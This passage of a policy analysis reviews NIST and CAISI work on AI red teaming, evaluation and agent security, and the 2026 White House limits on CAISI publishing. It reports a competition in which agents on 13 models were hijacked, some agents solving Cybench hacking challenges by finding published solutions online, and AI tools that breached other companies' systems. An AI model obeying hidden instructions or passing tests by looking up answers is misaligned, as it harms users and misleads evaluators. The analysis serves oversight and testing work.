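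About a year later, CAISI helped to analyse a much larger exercise, a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

That is an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, far more than a single company's red team is likely to make by hand. If an attack has a one in 5,000 chance of working, a team that makes 300 independent attempts will find nothing 94% of the time, but 19,000 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The competition therefore supports the earlier warning against concluding that a model is safe because a few hundred attacks failed. However, "at least one success" is a low bar and does not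 mean that all 13 models were equally weak.

The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. A supplier choosing a model for the lab assistant should therefore ask for results on hijacking specifically. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were also likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. Methods that have defeated a robust model are therefore a good starting point for testing a less robust one.

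CAISI will receive data from the competition to improve its own tests. The data will include the strategies people used, an item the second draft had dropped from its documentation list.

### Models that look up the answers

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. CAISI reviewed records of its agents' work and found that some had solved hacking challenges by finding the solutions online. On Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, NIST counts three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the other models tested.

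Finding a published solution takes some skill, but it is different from breaking into a system nobody has written about. NIST suggests using AI tools to help review transcripts and giving models clear rules about what they may use. This is more practical advice on checking results than either misuse-risk draft gives for red teaming.

NIST has also started withholding test material from developers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme announced in July that grades models on exclusive data. This should make it harder for a model to score well by having already seen the questions, though the programme measures performance rather than attacking safeguards.

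### The newer guidance

NIST's newer documents separate subjects that the agency tried to connect in NIST AI 800-1. The draft NIST AI 800-2 deals with automated benchmarks, from choosing a test to reporting the scores, but not with red teaming. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report, covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. It mainly describes open problems rather than practices, so it does not replace the advice in Objective 6 on responding to misuse.

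In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on the security of AI agents, including how to measure it. The following month it announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative addresses a gap in the Profile, which has little on agents. But a standard for verifying an agent's identity would not stop an authorised agent from obeying instructions hidden in a file.

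Two other projects come from NIST's cybersecurity staff. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The control overlays adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including agents. The catalogue already has a control for red-team exercises, in the older cybersecurity sense of simulated attacks on an organisation's systems.

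None of these documents takes over the link the misuse-risk drafts made between attacking safeguards and deciding on release.

### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, the White House gave other agencies the lead on some of the most sensitive tests. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The lead agencies only consult NIST's director, among others, and the order does not mention CAISI.

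Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. METR's three-week exercises suggest that 30 days is enough for useful red teaming. But the order covers measuring a model's capabilities and does not mention attacking its safeguards. It also rules out using this section of the order to require a licence or approval before release.

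A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relies on unnamed sources. CAISI would reportedly continue testing internally, and some officials thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

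Secrecy makes sense for an unfixed flaw or a ranking of which models write the best malware, but much less for the rest of a test's record. In a letter published by his office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that outside researchers and companies use CAISI's findings, including those on DeepSeek's security flaws.

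The administration finalised its voluntary cyber tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to release key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

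Although CAISI has been mostly silent, it published an evaluation of a Chinese model in late November, so the restriction on publishing seems to fall most heavily on American models. In late 2024, by contrast, US AISI and its British counterpart published reports on tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The centre and the new task force

The centre, now called CAISSI, had an unsettled year even before the White House brought it closer. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and NIST's director has been filling in. ABC News reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

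In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new federal task force on AI, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's job is to coordinate the government's work on AI. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to its science and cyber directors, not to him. CAISI also has a role in the framework for testing models before release, Reuters notes, but the government has not publicly explained how that role relates to the task force.

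A White House official justified the move by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Being closer to the president could give the centre more money and more influence over what happens after a bad result. The pause on reports is more worrying than the move, because publishing the methods and a summary of each result would help guard against political interference.

### What carried over from the earlier advice

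| Earlier recommendation | CAISI's work since 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test abilities and safeguards | Both for DeepSeek; attacks on agents and on two US companies' products | Carried over, but unclear for most US models |
| Test for bias and everyday harm | Little beyond political answers from Chinese models | Largely dropped |
| Use diverse teams | Staff from several agencies; an open competition with over 400 people | Range of skills carried over; testers' backgrounds unknown |
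| Use independent testers | Government staff who do not work for the developer | Carried over |
| Give testers enough resources | Models without safeguards, and classified facilities | Access carried over; time and team size unknown |
| Document the tests | Detailed methods for DeepSeek, little on unreleased US models | Cannot be judged for most tests |
| Act on the results | Fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | Cannot be judged since |

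CAISI's testing is more independent than the testing the second draft recommends, because the agreements bring in testers whose salaries do not depend on a model's launch. But freedom to publish also matters, and the White House has restricted it in the way that earlier commenters feared developers would.

The evidence is weakest on whether developers act on what red teams find. OpenAI repaired the flaws a red team reported to it within one day, but a fix was possible and did not require withdrawing a product. A harder case would be an unreleased model whose safeguards CAISI's testers could defeat at will, with no repair ready and the launch a week away. The testing agreements are voluntary, and if such a case has arisen among the 40 or more evaluations, the public does not know what the developer did.
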